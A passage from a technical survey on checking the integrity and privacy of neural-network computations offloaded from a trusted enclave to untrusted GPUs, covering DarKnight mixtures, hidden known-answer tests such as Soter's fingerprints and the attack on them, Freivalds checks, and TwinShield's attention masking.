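Preparing Wr still takes the most work. An enclave with time to compute Wr during the request could compute Wx itself and wouldn't need the repeat, so the method is worthwhile only if the masks are prepared in advance or by another trusted machine.

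Exact arithmetic also slows the system down. Batan Arachchige and colleagues compared their floating-point noise with *Slalom*'s masks on the same parts of a language model. With *Slalom*'s masks, the model took 2 seconds longer to generate 400 tokens and almost 5 seconds longer to generate 800.

### How DarKnight avoids preparing the masks

DarKnight lets the accelerators compute the mask's effect themselves. Hashemi and colleagues designed it mainly for training, where a stored Wr quickly goes out of date. Their first version used floating-point numbers, but the final version, from 2021, uses integers modulo p = 2²⁵ − 39.

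The enclave takes K inputs and one random noise vector r, and combines them into K + 1 mixtures. Mixture i is

mᵢ = α₁ᵢx₁ + α₂ᵢx₂ + … + α_Kᵢx_K + βᵢr,

where the enclave draws the coefficients at random and keeps them secret. Each GPU receives one mixture and multiplies it by W. The answers combine Wx₁, …, Wx_K and Wr in the same proportions, so the enclave has K + 1 equations for K + 1 unknowns. It solves them by multiplying by the inverse of the coefficient matrix, keeps the K real results and discards Wr.

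To check the answers, the enclave sends one more mixture to another GPU. The enclave then has K + 2 equations and can calculate each result in two ways. The running example shows this for K = 1, with r = (60, 88).

| GPU | Mixture | Input it receives | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + r | (64, 95) | y₁ = (9, 11) |
| 2 | x + 2r | (23, 82) | y₂ = (90, 96) |
| 3 | 2x + r | (68, 1) | y₃ = (38, 38) |

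The enclave can calculate Wx as 2y₁ − y₂ or as y₃ − y₁, and both give (29, 27). If GPU 1 adds 10 to its first number, the two calculations give 49 and 19 instead of 29, so the check fails.

This scheme needs K + 2 computations for K inputs. At K = 4, that is 1.5 computations per input, compared with 2 for repeating every call. For the Llama matrix and K = 4, the enclave would do about 124,000 multiplications per input, or 0.2% of the layer's total, to mix the inputs, recover the results and check them.

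### What the extra mixture can detect

The K + 2 mixtures are made from only K + 1 vectors, so some combination of them must equal zero:

h₁m₁ + h₂m₂ + … + h_(K+2)m_(K+2) = 0.

The enclave can calculate the numbers hᵢ from its coefficients. In the example, 3m₁ − m₂ − m₃ = 0. Because W is linear, correct answers satisfy the same relation. If GPU i adds cᵢ to its answer, the check passes only when

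h₁c₁ + h₂c₂ + … + h_(K+2)c_(K+2) = 0.

Every hᵢ must be nonzero, because the check would leave out any GPU whose hᵢ is zero. The enclave can ensure this by choosing coefficients for which any K + 1 of the answers are enough to recover the results.

| What the GPUs do | Outcome |
|---|---|
| One GPU alters its answer | Always fails |
| Several alter their answers, but one is honest and its input stays hidden from the others | Fails, except with probability at most 1/(p − 1) |
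| All add the same constant without sharing their inputs | Fails, except with probability at most 1/(p − 1) |
| All use the same wrong matrix W′ | **Always passes** |
| One adversary sees every mixture and controls at least two answers | **Can always pass** |

The second row holds because the honest GPU's coefficients are secret. Even if the other GPUs share everything they receive, the ratios between the hᵢ still depend on those coefficients. If the enclave draws the coefficients uniformly from all the choices that make every hᵢ non-zero, the dishonest GPUs have at most a 1 in 33.6 million chance of making their errors cancel. This supports Hashemi and colleagues' claim that the check works even if all but one of the GPUs return wrong answers.

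The wrong matrix W′ passes because the check uses no trusted computation of Wr. The answers therefore satisfy the relation exactly, and the enclave recovers W′x.

### What happens when one adversary owns every accelerator

An adversary who sees all K + 2 mixtures can find the hᵢ without knowing the inputs or the coefficients, by solving a small linear system for the combination of mixtures that gives zero. In the example, the adversary finds 3m₁ = m₂ + m₃, then adds 10 to the first number of y₁ and 30 to the first number of y₂. Both calculations now give (19, 27), so the check passes.

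Using a single GPU K + 2 times has the same weakness, and so does adding more noise. With M noise vectors, the enclave needs K + M + 1 mixtures for the check but makes them from only K + M vectors, so the adversary can always find a relation among the mixtures. A repeat with a secret coefficient avoids this problem because the enclave subtracts a value of Wr that the adversary never sees.

Hashemi and colleagues assume that only some of the GPUs collude. In the first version of their paper, from 2020, they assumed that one adversary could see every masked input. The integrity check can't work under that assumption. In an appendix to that version, they claim only that the check detects a single faulty computation, or several from GPUs that don't collude.

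The 2020 privacy proof has a related problem. It bounds what the mixtures reveal together by adding up what each reveals separately, which isn't valid when they share the same noise. In the example, either of the first two mixtures alone hides x, but anyone who has both can compute x as 2m₁ − m₂.

The later versions of DarKnight give each GPU at most one mixture. *Privacy and Integrity Preserving Training Using Trusted Hardware* (Hashemi, Wang and Annavaram, 2021) also shows that M noise vectors protect the inputs when M GPUs collude. With K = 4 inputs, M = 3 noise vectors and the extra mixture for checking, DarKnight needs eight GPUs, or two computations per input, which is as much GPU computation as repeating every call.

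### Why the check doesn't carry over to training

Training has a forward pass, which computes the model's outputs, and a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. The check above covers the linear layers of the forward pass.

In the backward pass, the change to each layer's weights is an average of products of an input xᵢ and an error signal δᵢ, which measures how the loss (the model's error on that example) depends on the layer's output. The enclave needs only the average, not the individual products. Each GPU multiplies its stored mixture of inputs by a mixture of error signals whose coefficients are public. The enclave scales each GPU's answer by a secret number and adds the results. Hashemi and colleagues choose all the coefficients so that the noise and the unwanted products cancel, leaving exactly the sum of the products xᵢδᵢ.

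One extra answer generally isn't enough to check this sum. With K = 2, each answer mixes six products, one for each pairing of the two error signals with the three vectors (two inputs and the noise). With only four answers for six unknowns, the enclave usually has nothing to compare. Hashemi and colleagues treat training as if there were still only K + 1 unknowns, and don't derive a second way to calculate the sum. The enclave could recalculate it with new secret coefficients, but that would require a full repeat.

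The GPUs also compute the error signals, without masks because these calculations don't use the private inputs. The extra mixture therefore provides no check on the error signals.

### How fast DarKnight runs

Hashemi and colleagues tested DarKnight with an SGX processor and NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti graphics cards, and emulated the communication between them on a 40-gigabit network. The table shows training times on ImageNet with K = 2. With overlapping, the enclave prepares one batch while the GPUs process another. The speed-ups with overlapping are derived from the published comparisons with unprotected GPUs.

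| | VGG16 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up over SGX alone, no overlapping | more than 8× | 4.2× | 2.2× |
| Speed-up over SGX alone, with overlapping | 11.4× | 5.3× | 2.9× |
| Share of time on linear layers, no overlapping | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| Share on non-linear steps in the enclave | 50% | 75% | 63% |
| Share on masking and unmasking | 19% | 1% | 8% |
| Share on communication | 26% | 20% | 23% |
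| Speed of three unprotected GPUs relative to DarKnight | 24× | 41× | 28× |

With overlapping, the average speed-up over SGX was 6.5 times. These tests used three GPUs for two inputs, which is just enough to recover the results and leaves no extra mixture for checking. The figures therefore include the overhead of privacy during training but not that of integrity checks.

The inference tests did include the check. On VGG16, DarKnight with K = 3 and the extra mixture ran about 13 times as fast as SGX alone. With K = 4 and no check, it ran 15 times as fast. The checked version was 1.45 times as fast as *Slalom* with its own integrity check, partly because DarKnight does not have to load and decrypt stored values of Wr.

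The enclave had only 128 MB of protected memory, and performance fell when K exceeded 4. Current server enclaves have far more memory and could use larger batches, which would reduce the extra GPU work per input. The non-linear steps would still run in the enclave, and they already took at least half the time.

After 100 passes through CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, all three models were within 0.01 of the accuracy of ordinary training. The floating-point workshop version lost less than 0.001 in accuracy on VGG16 with CIFAR-100, a similar dataset.

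### Later work

DarKnight's result is still cited, but recent systems for language models have mostly taken a different approach. *A Survey of Secure Computation Using Trusted Execution Environments* (2023) reports the 6.5-fold training speed-up and lists DarKnight alongside Goten, which adjusts how it converts values to integers as the weights change during training. Batan Arachchige and colleagues name *Slalom* as their closest predecessor and, like it, compute the masks' effects in advance.

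DarKnight's mixtures would suit the fixed weight matrices of a language model, since many tokens pass through the same matrix. They don't work directly for attention, where the inputs in a batch don't share a W.

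## Hidden test inputs with known answers

Instead of repeating a computation, the enclave can send an input z whose correct output f(z) it already knows, and compare the accelerator's answer with that output. This is a known-answer test. The enclave hides the tests among real inputs so that the accelerator can't treat them differently:

1. Before any requests arrive, choose some test inputs and compute their outputs inside the enclave or on another trusted machine.
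2. Put n real inputs and m tests into one batch, in a secret random order.
3. Send the batch to the accelerator, which applies f to every entry.
4. Restore the original order and compare the answers to the tests with the stored outputs.
5. If they all match, accept the real results. Otherwise, reject the whole batch.
6. Delete the tests, and use new ones in a new order next time.

When the accelerator multiplies a batch by a weight matrix, each entry in the batch can be the data for one token. Adding two test inputs to a batch of 32 tokens makes 34 entries, so the accelerator does about 6% more work.

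An accelerator that consistently computes the same wrong function g always passes an exact repeat check, but it fails a known-answer test whenever g(z) differs from the correct answer f(z). If it replaces W with W + E, the error in the test answer is Ez, which is zero with probability at most 1/p when z is uniformly random modulo p. It also fails if it adds a constant to every answer.

An accelerator that responds only to a trigger passes if no test contains it, unless the enclave masks the real inputs.

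The main weakness of known-answer tests is that the enclave never checks the real results. An adversary who can identify the tests can answer them correctly and alter everything else. Repeats with secret coefficients avoid this problem because they work even when the adversary knows which request is the repeat.

### The probability of missing every test

Suppose the adversary can't distinguish the tests from the real inputs and alters t of the n + m entries. There are C(n + m, t) ways to choose t entries, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Only C(n, t) of these choices contain no test. The random order makes all choices equally good guesses, so

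P(escape) = C(n, t) / C(n + m, t).

If a batch contains 32 real inputs and two tests, an adversary who alters one entry has a 32/34, or 94%, chance of escaping detection. If the adversary alters one entry in each of 50 batches, the probability of escaping every time is (32/34)⁵⁰, or about 5%.

The table gives the probability of escape from a single batch with 32 real inputs.

| Entries altered | 1 test (3% more work) | 2 tests (6% more work) | 8 tests (25% more work) |
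|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 94% | 80% |
| 8 | 76% | 58% | 14% |
| 16 | 52% | 27% | 1% |
| 32 | 3% | 0.2% | about 1 in 77 million |

An adversary who alters one entry at a time gets an average of n/m wrong results accepted before failing a test, or 16 with two tests per batch. Spreading the alterations over more batches doesn't change this average, because each alteration carries the same 6% risk of detection. The tests are therefore good at catching an accelerator that often alters results, but an adversary who needs only one wrong result accepted will probably succeed.

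### How Soter makes new tests from ten stored inputs

The enclave can also use this method for non-linear functions, because it can compute f(z) in advance for any function f and test input z. But it can't safely reuse z, since an adversary who records the inputs would notice the repeat. Each new test therefore needs another slow computation in the enclave.

Shen, Qi and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this in *SOTER* by deriving new tests from a small stored set. Their system protects a company's model on a customer's device. By default, the GPU gets about 80% of the suitable operations, with their weights multiplied by secret numbers. The enclave runs the rest, including the network's first two operations, so that the adversary can't use the user's input to work out which entries are real.

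Shen and colleagues call their tests fingerprints. For a linear operation F, the method works as follows:

1. During setup, the enclave generates ten random inputs z₁, …, z₁₀ and computes F(z₁), …, F(z₁₀).
2. Each time it sends data to the GPU, it picks some of the ten at random and draws a random coefficient αᵢ for each.
3. It adds the chosen inputs in those proportions to make a new test, z = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + ….
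4. It combines the stored outputs in the same proportions. Because F is linear, this gives the correct output, F(z).
5. It shuffles z with the real data, sends both, and compares the GPU's answer for z with F(z).
6. If they differ, it can stop and repeat the setup with new secret numbers.

The earlier matrix W = [[2, 3], [5, 1]], modulo 101, shows how this works with two stored inputs.

| | Input | Correct output |
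|---|---|---|
| First stored input | (1, 2) | (8, 7) |
| Second stored input | (3, 1) | (9, 16) |
| New test: 4 × first + 5 × second | (19, 13) | (77, 7) |

An accelerator that uses the wrong matrix [[2, 3], [5, 2]] would return (77, 20) and fail.

For the Llama matrix, combining ten stored inputs and their outputs takes about 184,000 multiplications, or 0.3% of the layer's total. The saving applies only to linear operations. It doesn't extend to ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, because ReLU doesn't preserve sums. For example, ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1) is 1, while ReLU(1 − 1) is 0. Shen and colleagues state that the saving also covers operations such as ReLU because ReLU(ax) = a·ReLU(x) for positive a, but that property only allows inputs to be scaled, and combining them also requires addition. This limit matters little in practice because linear operations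 account for most of the computation.

### Soter's speed and detection rate

Shen and colleagues tested six models with an SGX processor and an NVIDIA 2080 Ti graphics card. The table shows the average time per input, in milliseconds, for four of them. The published times for the other two, ResNet152 and DenseNet121, don't add up to their stated totals.

| Model | Enclave | GPU | Transfers | Integrity check | Total |
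|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| AlexNet | 1.65 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 2.88 |
| VGG19 | 25.38 | 14.24 | 0.83 | 4.56 | 45.01 |
| Transformer | 439.52 | 204.93 | 41.52 | 73.77 | 759.74 |

Soter's check took 10–12% of the total time, and the operations that stayed in the enclave took more than half. Soter ran up to about four times as fast as a system that kept the whole model in the enclave, but 3–27% slower than one that left part of the model unprotected on the GPU and didn't check the results.

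To test detection, Shen and colleagues made 10,000 random changes to the weights on the GPU. Soter detected all of them, 99.9% within ten fingerprints, and raised no false alarms. But changing the weights affects the tests as well as the real data, so this experiment covered only an adversary who doesn't try to answer the tests correctly.

Their evidence that the tests stay hidden is weaker. They measured the distances between randomly sampled fingerprints and found the same bell-shaped distribution as for normal inputs. Fixed fingerprints gave a clearly different distribution. But distance is only one property of the data, and an adversary could examine others.

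### Why the tests become recognisable

Combining a few fixed vectors can produce endless different results, but they all share a pattern. Suppose the enclave stores only two inputs, (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 3). Multiplying the first by a and the second by b, then adding them, gives (a, b, 2a + 3b), so the third number is always twice the first plus three times the second. A real input such as (4, 5, 6) doesn't fit, because its third number would have to be 23.

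Every test lies in the same plane within three-dimensional space. Similarly, combinations of ten stored inputs lie in a ten-dimensional subspace. An input to the Llama matrix has 4,096 numbers, so ten suitable ones would be enough to calculate the other 4,086. Real data would almost never fit this pattern by chance.

An adversary that records enough traffic can work out the subspace without knowing the stored inputs, because the subspace stays the same while users' data changes from one request to the next. Saini and colleagues showed this in February 2026 by simulating Soter. The adversary couldn't tell the tests from the real data until it had seen enough tests to cover the whole subspace. With ten stored inputs, this took ten tests in each of two sets of recorded traffic. After that, it identified the tests every time. It could then answer them correctly and alter the other results, which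 raises its probability of escaping detection to 100%.

Saini and colleagues tried two repairs, and neither worked. In the first, the enclave combined only a random subset of the stored inputs each time. This is the same as giving the other inputs a coefficient of zero, so the tests stayed in the same subspace and the adversary only needed to see more tests.

The second repair was to store more inputs. The attack then took longer, roughly in proportion to the number stored, but it still always succeeded. An enclave with 128 MB of protected memory could store at most about 56 inputs with their outputs for one matrix in each layer of Llama 3 8B, even if it used the memory for nothing else.

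With 4,096 stored inputs, the tests could cover the whole space, but the method would no longer save computation. Combining all the stored inputs and their outputs would take about 75 million multiplications per test, while computing Wz directly takes 58.7 million.

More generally, ten stored inputs can't produce more than ten independent tests, because the eleventh has to be a combination of the first ten. The enclave could replace the stored set after every ten tests, but it would then compute one trusted output per test, saving no computation.

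*TSQP* (2025), a system for protecting quantised networks on phones and similar devices, uses the same kind of test, according to Saini and colleagues. They studied the mechanism in Soter and didn't report a separate experiment on TSQP.

### How far the result applies to real systems

Saini and colleagues simulated Soter's protocol rather than attacking a running copy, and they drew the real inputs from a normal distribution. The subspace follows from how Soter constructs its tests, so it doesn't depend on this assumption. But the adversary must also separate the tests from the real data, and normally distributed data makes this easier because it has no repeating structure of its own.

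Data inside a language model is less random. For example, if every request begins with the same instructions, many of the same vectors appear each time, and the adversary might at first confuse them with the tests. It could probably remove exact duplicates, but subtler patterns might take more work to filter out. An experiment with data from a real model would show how much this repetition matters. It seems unlikely to make the method reliable, because the tests would be safe only while users' data happened to resemble them.

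### Why designers reuse the stored inputs

Saini and colleagues measured the overhead of fresh masks using TransLinkGuard's protocol on Llama 3 8B. The table compares it with the overhead of combining ten stored masks.

| | Fresh masks | Combinations of ten stored masks |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for one layer | 224 MB | 0.7 MB |
| Computation for one layer | 70 ms | 0.23 ms |
| Time to first token, 128-token prompt | 187 s | 3.61 s |
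| Tokens per second, batches of 8 | 0.5 | 18.6 |

Even the unsafe shortcut was slow compared with the unprotected model, which produced 240 tokens per second. For Llama 3.1 405B, computing the effect of a fresh mask took almost a second per layer.

These figures are a reason to reuse masks, but applying them to fresh known-answer tests overestimates the time those tests take. A system that hides its inputs needs a mask for every token, whereas one test can cover a whole batch. At 70 ms per layer, one fresh test for the same matrix in all 32 layers would take a little over two seconds, whether the prompt has 10 tokens or 1,000. The delay becomes serious again if the enclave runs a new test for every token while the model writes its answer. Saini and colleagues similarly describe the shortcut as necessary for masking large models but only tempting for integrity checks.

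### Possible repairs

The developers of Soter and TSQP do not appear to have published a reply. Saini and colleagues suggest that a trusted server could prepare single-use random vectors and their outputs and send them to the enclave. This would fix the flaw, but the device would depend on a network connection.

They also consider having the enclave look for suspicious requests and limit or stop them, but reject this as a full solution because the flaw would remain. This defense would do little for Soter anyway, since the adversary can learn the subspace by watching ordinary requests.

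An enclave that already hides its inputs with one-time pads can also use unused masks as tests. It stores each mask r with the product Wr, so it can send r by itself and check that the answer is Wr. The masked inputs and the tests are independent and uniformly random, so recording more traffic doesn't help the adversary tell them apart. The escape formula applies as long as the enclave uses each mask only once. Adding two tests to 32 real inputs requires 6% more masks.

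Repeating two of the 32 inputs with secret coefficients would take the same extra work on the accelerator as the hidden tests and miss a single alteration about as often. Repeats need masks only on the second copy, while hidden tests need them on every real input. But the tests finish with the batch, so the enclave can check them before it uses any of the results. The Freivalds check needs no hidden tests because it checks the real results directly.

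### Hiding copies and tests together

An adversary who alters one result usually goes undetected because the tests cover only a few entries. Sending several copies of the same real input makes it much harder to avoid detection. If the enclave requires the results for all the copies to match, the adversary has to alter every one of them without altering any test result.

*Verifiable computations for dynamic encrypted control* (Schlor and Allgöwer, 2026) uses this combination for industrial controllers. A controller reads a measurement from a machine, such as its speed, and calculates how the machine should respond. In the paper's system, an untrusted cloud server does this calculation with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The sensor that takes the measurement and the actuator that applies the response are trusted, so together they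 take the place of the enclave.

The encryption hides the data but doesn't protect the results, because the server can add an error to an encrypted number just as it does any other addition. However, the encryption does serve the same purpose as the masks, because encrypting the same number twice gives different ciphertexts, so the server can't recognise the copies by comparing them.

The sensor sends nᵣ copies of the real measurement and n_c test signals in a secret random order. The actuator accepts the response only if all the copies agree and all the tests give the expected answers. An adversary who tries to change the response has to choose exactly the right nᵣ signals, so

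P(escape) = 1 / C(nᵣ + n_c, nᵣ).

This is the earlier formula with t = n. For a fixed total number of signals, it is smallest when half are copies and half are tests.

| Copies of the real signal | Tests | Probability of escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 in 45 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 in 252 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 in 184,756 |

This protects much better than hiding two tests among 32 different inputs, but only one of the ten or twenty calculations is useful. Schlor and Allgöwer expect the extra calculations to add almost no time on the server, because many homomorphic schemes can process several values at once. The sensor and the actuator still have to encrypt and decrypt every signal. A busy GPU running a language model would have much less spare capacity.

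### Tests for a system with memory

A controller's response also depends on its internal state, which carries information from earlier measurements, so a fixed list of inputs and outputs is not enough. Schlor and Allgöwer use sine waves as test inputs. When a sine wave enters a stable linear controller, the output settles into another sine wave of the same frequency, with a different height and timing. The trusted side can calculate both from a formula, without running the controller. It also chooses the starting state so that the output follows the formula from the first step.

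The state stays on the server, which limits how often the order can change. If the sensor shuffled only the new measurements, they would no longer match their states. The trusted side must also send the states in the new order, which it can do when it resets or re-encrypts them. Until then, an adversary who has guessed correctly can keep altering the response. If the probability of guessing correctly for one order is p, the probability of guessing correctly for k different orders is pᵏ. With five copies and five tests, this is 1 in 252 for one order and 1 in 63,504 for two. A weight matrix has no internal state, so an enclave could use a new order for every batch.

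Schlor and Allgöwer also prove that a replay attack, in which the server resends responses it recorded earlier, has zero probability of going undetected. To pass, the replay would have to start a whole number of cycles after the recording, and the server doesn't know the frequencies of the test signals. For most frequencies, the sampled values never repeat exactly.

The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but some homomorphic schemes introduce small errors. The actuator then needs a tolerance, which could let a replay pass if it starts at nearly the right moment. If the tolerance is 1% of a test signal's height, a replay that starts at a random moment has about a 0.3% chance of matching one signal. With five unrelated frequencies, the chance is about 1 in 3 trillion. Schlor and Allgöwer outline several ways to set the tolerance but leave the size of the errors to future work.

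The paper gives no such probability for a server that changes the controller itself. The server could alter the controller's behaviour at only a few frequencies. All the copies of the real signal would still agree, and the tests would reveal the change only if one of them used an affected frequency. Keeping the test frequencies secret makes this risky for the server, and adding more of them or changing them regularly increases the risk. The method has no experimental results yet, so its speed and false-alarm rate on a real controller are unknown.

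## Checking a matrix product without repeating it

In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that checks a matrix product with far less work than computing it. An enclave can use the test to check whether the accelerator's result is correct, rather than whether it matches another result from the same accelerator, so an adversary gains nothing by copying an earlier modification. The test needs no masks because it works even if the adversary knows the inputs, the weights and the results, as long as the adversary doesn't know the enclave's random numbers.

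### Mixing the inputs

Suppose the enclave has B inputs for the same weight matrix W. It places them side by side as the columns of a matrix X, so the correct result is Y = WX, with one column of outputs per input. The accelerator returns a claimed Y, and the enclave does the following, modulo p:

1. Draw a secret vector s of B random numbers, each uniform between 0 and p − 1.
2. Mix the inputs in those proportions to get a single input, Xs.
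3. Multiply it by W to get W(Xs).
4. Mix the claimed outputs in the same proportions to get Ys.
5. Accept Y if Ys = W(Xs).

In papers where the inputs are rows, the same test is written sY = (sX)W. A correct result always passes because multiplication by W is linear, so mixing the inputs before multiplying gives the same result as mixing the outputs afterward.

The table uses the earlier matrix W = [[2, 3], [5, 1]], modulo 101, with two inputs and s = (5, 9).

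| | First | Second | Mixture: 5 × first + 9 × second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (4, 7) | (1, 2) | (29, 53) |
| Correct output | (29, 27) | (8, 7) | (15, 97) |
| Output with 10 added to the first number | (39, 27) | (18, 7) | (54, 97) |

The enclave multiplies (29, 53) by W and gets (15, 97). The altered outputs give (54, 97), so they fail the check. A repeat check in which the enclave only subtracts the masks would not detect an identical shift like this one.

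### Why a wrong product rarely passes

Let D = Y − WX be the error in the claimed result. The check passes only if Ds = 0. If the result is wrong, D has a non-zero entry somewhere, say in row i and column j. Row i of Ds is

Dᵢ₁s₁ + Dᵢ₂s₂ + … + DᵢBs_B.

Exactly one value of sⱼ makes this sum zero, whatever the other random numbers are. The enclave picks that value with probability 1/p, so the soundness error is at most 1/p. In the example, the shift would pass the check only if s₁ + s₂ were zero modulo 101, which has probability 1/101.

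If the enclave draws from a smaller set of N values, the soundness error is at most 1/N, and k independent checks reduce this bound to 1/Nᵏ.

For two square matrices of size n, the check takes about 3n² multiplications, compared with n³ for the product. At n = 4,096, that is 50 million instead of 69 billion. For the Llama matrix and 32 tokens, the enclave does 59.3 million multiplications instead of 1.88 billion. Nearly all of the 59.3 million come from step 3, which multiplies a vector by the whole of W. The check would therefore save nothing with one token at a time, which is how a model generates text for a single user.

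### Preparing the check in advance

Tramèr and Boneh solved the single-input problem by mixing the outputs instead of the inputs. For the Llama matrix, s then has 14,336 random numbers, one per output. Before any request arrives, the enclave computes the projection t = Wᵀs, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. This gives 4,096 numbers. For each input x and claimed output y, the enclave checks that

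s·y = t·x,

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. A correct result passes because s·(Wx) = (Wᵀs)·x.

With s = (6, 4), the small matrix gives t = (32, 22). For x = (4, 7), t·x is 80 modulo 101. The dot product of s with the correct output (29, 27) is also 80 modulo 101, while the altered output (39, 27) gives 39.

The check takes 18,432 multiplications, about 1/3,200 of the layer's total. The enclave also no longer needs to store W, only s and t. For VGG16, this cut memory from 550 MB to 36 MB. As with masks, the enclave still needs the correct W when it prepares t.

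Computing t takes as much work as computing the effect of one mask, but the enclave can reuse t for every later input. It can use each mask only once because the accelerator receives the sum of the mask and the data. The accelerator never receives s or t, and the only information it gets about them is whether its results passed.

Tramèr and Boneh show that using the same s for n checks multiplies the soundness error by at most n, since the chance that at least one of n events happens is at most the sum of their individual chances. The risk is lower if the enclave stops at the first failure, because the adversary then gets only one guess. An enclave that continues after a failure should draw a new s, since each failure rules out some possible values of s.

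Their system runs two checks per layer, with random numbers between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹. The soundness error is about 1 in 1.1 trillion per layer, and less than 1 in 22 billion for a network of 50 layers. One check with numbers up to 2⁴⁰ would be about as strong, but the products would exceed 2⁵³, the limit for exact integers in double precision.

### The speeds measured in 2018

Tramèr and Boneh tested the system on an Intel Core i7-6700 desktop processor, whose SGX enclave had 128 MB of protected memory, and an NVIDIA TITAN XP graphics card. The table shows how many times more images per second the system processed than the enclave alone.

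| Model | Check only | Check and masks |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 20.3× | 10.7× |
| MobileNet, simplified | 6.4× | 4.1× |
| ResNets with 18 to 152 layers | 6.6–14.4× | 4.4–9.0× |

The simplified MobileNet leaves out some activation functions, so the enclave can check two operations as one. The standard version sped up only 3.6-fold with the check alone, because it does little computation per layer, which leaves less to save. The masked ResNet runs performed all the necessary operations but used placeholder values for the masks' effects, so they measure only speed.

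Masking reduced VGG16's gain by almost half, because masked data has to return to the enclave after every layer, while without masks the GPU can run the whole network before it sends anything back. The GPU's work took at most 10% of the total time, so the speed depended mostly on checking and masking in the enclave.

SGX's small memory doesn't fully explain the gains. When Tramèr and Boneh ran the same processor outside its protected mode, VGG16 still ran 19.5 times as fast with the check alone and 8.1 times as fast with masks. But the unprotected GPU was more than 50 times as fast as the enclave, so it was at least twice as fast as the best checked run.

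### When the adversary knows the random numbers

The proof assumes that the adversary chooses its error D without knowing s. If it knows s, it can choose D so that Ds = 0. In the batch example, where s was (5, 9), the adversary can add 9 to the first number of the first output and subtract 5 from the first number of the second. The two errors cancel in the mixture, since 5 × 9 − 9 × 5 = 0. They still cancel if the adversary multiplies both by the same number, so their size has no limit.

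Alpay and Başaran measured this in 2026 while designing records that let readers verify published hardware benchmarks. Each record included the seed for the random numbers so that anyone could repeat the check. On an NVIDIA H200, they altered a product by half its norm, a measure of the matrix's overall size, in a way that a check using those numbers could not detect. The largest difference between the two sides of the check, relative to the size of the result, was 2.36 × 10⁻⁴. This was within the tolerance, so the check accepted the altered product.

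They repeated the test with random numbers derived from a hash of the claimed output. The difference rose to 0.636, so the output failed the check. With this approach, called the Fiat–Shamir method, any change to the output also changes the random numbers, so the adversary can't design the error around them in advance. The test with hash-derived numbers also detected the error in all four of the identically corrupted copies described earlier, which the test with published numbers had missed.

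The adversary can calculate the hash too, so it could try wrong outputs until one passed. With a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, this would take about a trillion attempts, which may be feasible for someone who owns a data centre. A public check therefore needs a smaller soundness error than a private one. An enclave can avoid the problem by keeping s secret or drawing it after the result arrives.

### What rounding lets through

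Most models use floating-point numbers, so the two sides of the check rarely agree exactly even when the result is correct. Alpay and Başaran measured this difference for correct products on a Blackwell workstation card, with matrices from 2,048 to 16,384 numbers wide.

| Number format | Difference for correct products |
|---|---|
| FP16 | 1.9–2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| TF32 | 2.7–3.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| BF16 | 1.5–1.8 × 10⁻³ |
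| FP8 | 1.6–1.8 × 10⁻³ |

The number format affected the difference much more than the size of the matrix did. An enclave that expects FP16 can therefore detect if the accelerator secretly uses FP8, which takes less compute. In the test, the FP8 product gave a difference of 1.58 × 10⁻³ against a tolerance of 6.06 × 10⁻⁴, so the check rejected it. But BF16 and FP8 give nearly the same difference, so a check with a tolerance suited to BF16 would probably accept an FP8 product.

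An attacker might try to force a larger tolerance by making the hardware less accurate. Alpay and Başaran ran an RTX 5090 for 14 minutes under heavy, rapidly changing loads, using only an ordinary cloud customer's access. The difference was the same at 80 °C as at 45 °C, and none of the 139,264 products they checked was wrong.

### Why attention is harder

In a transformer, fixed weight matrices turn each token's data into three vectors, called its query, key and value. The prepared check works for these multiplications. Attention then combines the vectors, which form the rows of three matrices, Q, K and V. Each layer has several attention heads that do this separately. With d numbers per vector, a head computes:

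1. The scores, S = QKᵀ/√d, one for each pair of tokens.
2. The exponentials, E, obtained by replacing each score v with eᵛ.
3. The product EV, with each row divided by the sum of the same row of E.

The exponentials and the division together make up the softmax.

Both factors in QKᵀ depend on the user's text, so the enclave can't do any work on them in advance. If it adds a mask R to Q, the GPU's answer contains the extra term RKᵀ, which the enclave can't compute until it has K. It can't compute a projection of K until then either.

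The check still takes little computation. For a prompt of 6,000 tokens and d = 128, computing QKᵀ takes 4.6 billion multiplications per head. The enclave can draw s and compare Q(Kᵀs) with the claimed product times s, which takes 37.5 million multiplications, or 0.8% as many. Three harder problems remain: masking the data, checking the exponentials, and moving the large score matrices between the GPU and the enclave.

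### How TwinShield masks and checks attention

TwinShield, the system by Xue and colleagues, has the GPU compute the extra terms as well. The enclave draws random masks R_Q and R_K and two secret numbers, a and b. It stacks Q + R_Q on top of aR_Q, stacks K + R_K on top of bR_K, and shuffles the rows of each stack. The GPU multiplies one stack by the transpose of the other. After restoring the order, the enclave has four blocks:

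| | (K + R_K)ᵀ | bR_Kᵀ |
|---|---|---|
| **Q + R_Q** | (Q + R_Q)(K + R_K)ᵀ | b(Q + R_Q)R_Kᵀ |
| **aR_Q** | aR_Q(K + R_K)ᵀ | abR_QR_Kᵀ |

To recover QKᵀ, the enclave divides out a and b, subtracts the top-right and bottom-left blocks from the top-left one, and adds the bottom-right one. For example, take the single numbers Q = 4, K = 7, R_Q = 2 and R_K = 3. After dividing out a and b, the blocks are 60, 18, 20 and 6, and 60 − 18 − 20 + 6 = 28, which is 4 × 7. The GPU does four times as many multiplications as it would for unmasked data, but the enclave only scales and adds.

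This masking seems weaker than a one-time pad because the GPU receives each mask twice, once added to the data and once multiplied by a. Xue and colleagues argue that there are too many possible row orders to guess, but an adversary could work on two rows at a time without knowing the whole order. It could guess a, divide one row by it and subtract the result from the other. A correct guess would leave a real row of Q, whose values mostly lie near zero, while a wrong guess would leave numbers that look uniform. With 128 tokens and an 8-bit a, as in their example, the adversary would have fewer than 17 million combinations to try. They suggest using a different multiplier for each row and adding random rows, but neither would do much to prevent a search by pairs. Such a search would expose the data but not necessarily defeat the integrity check, which uses separate secret values.

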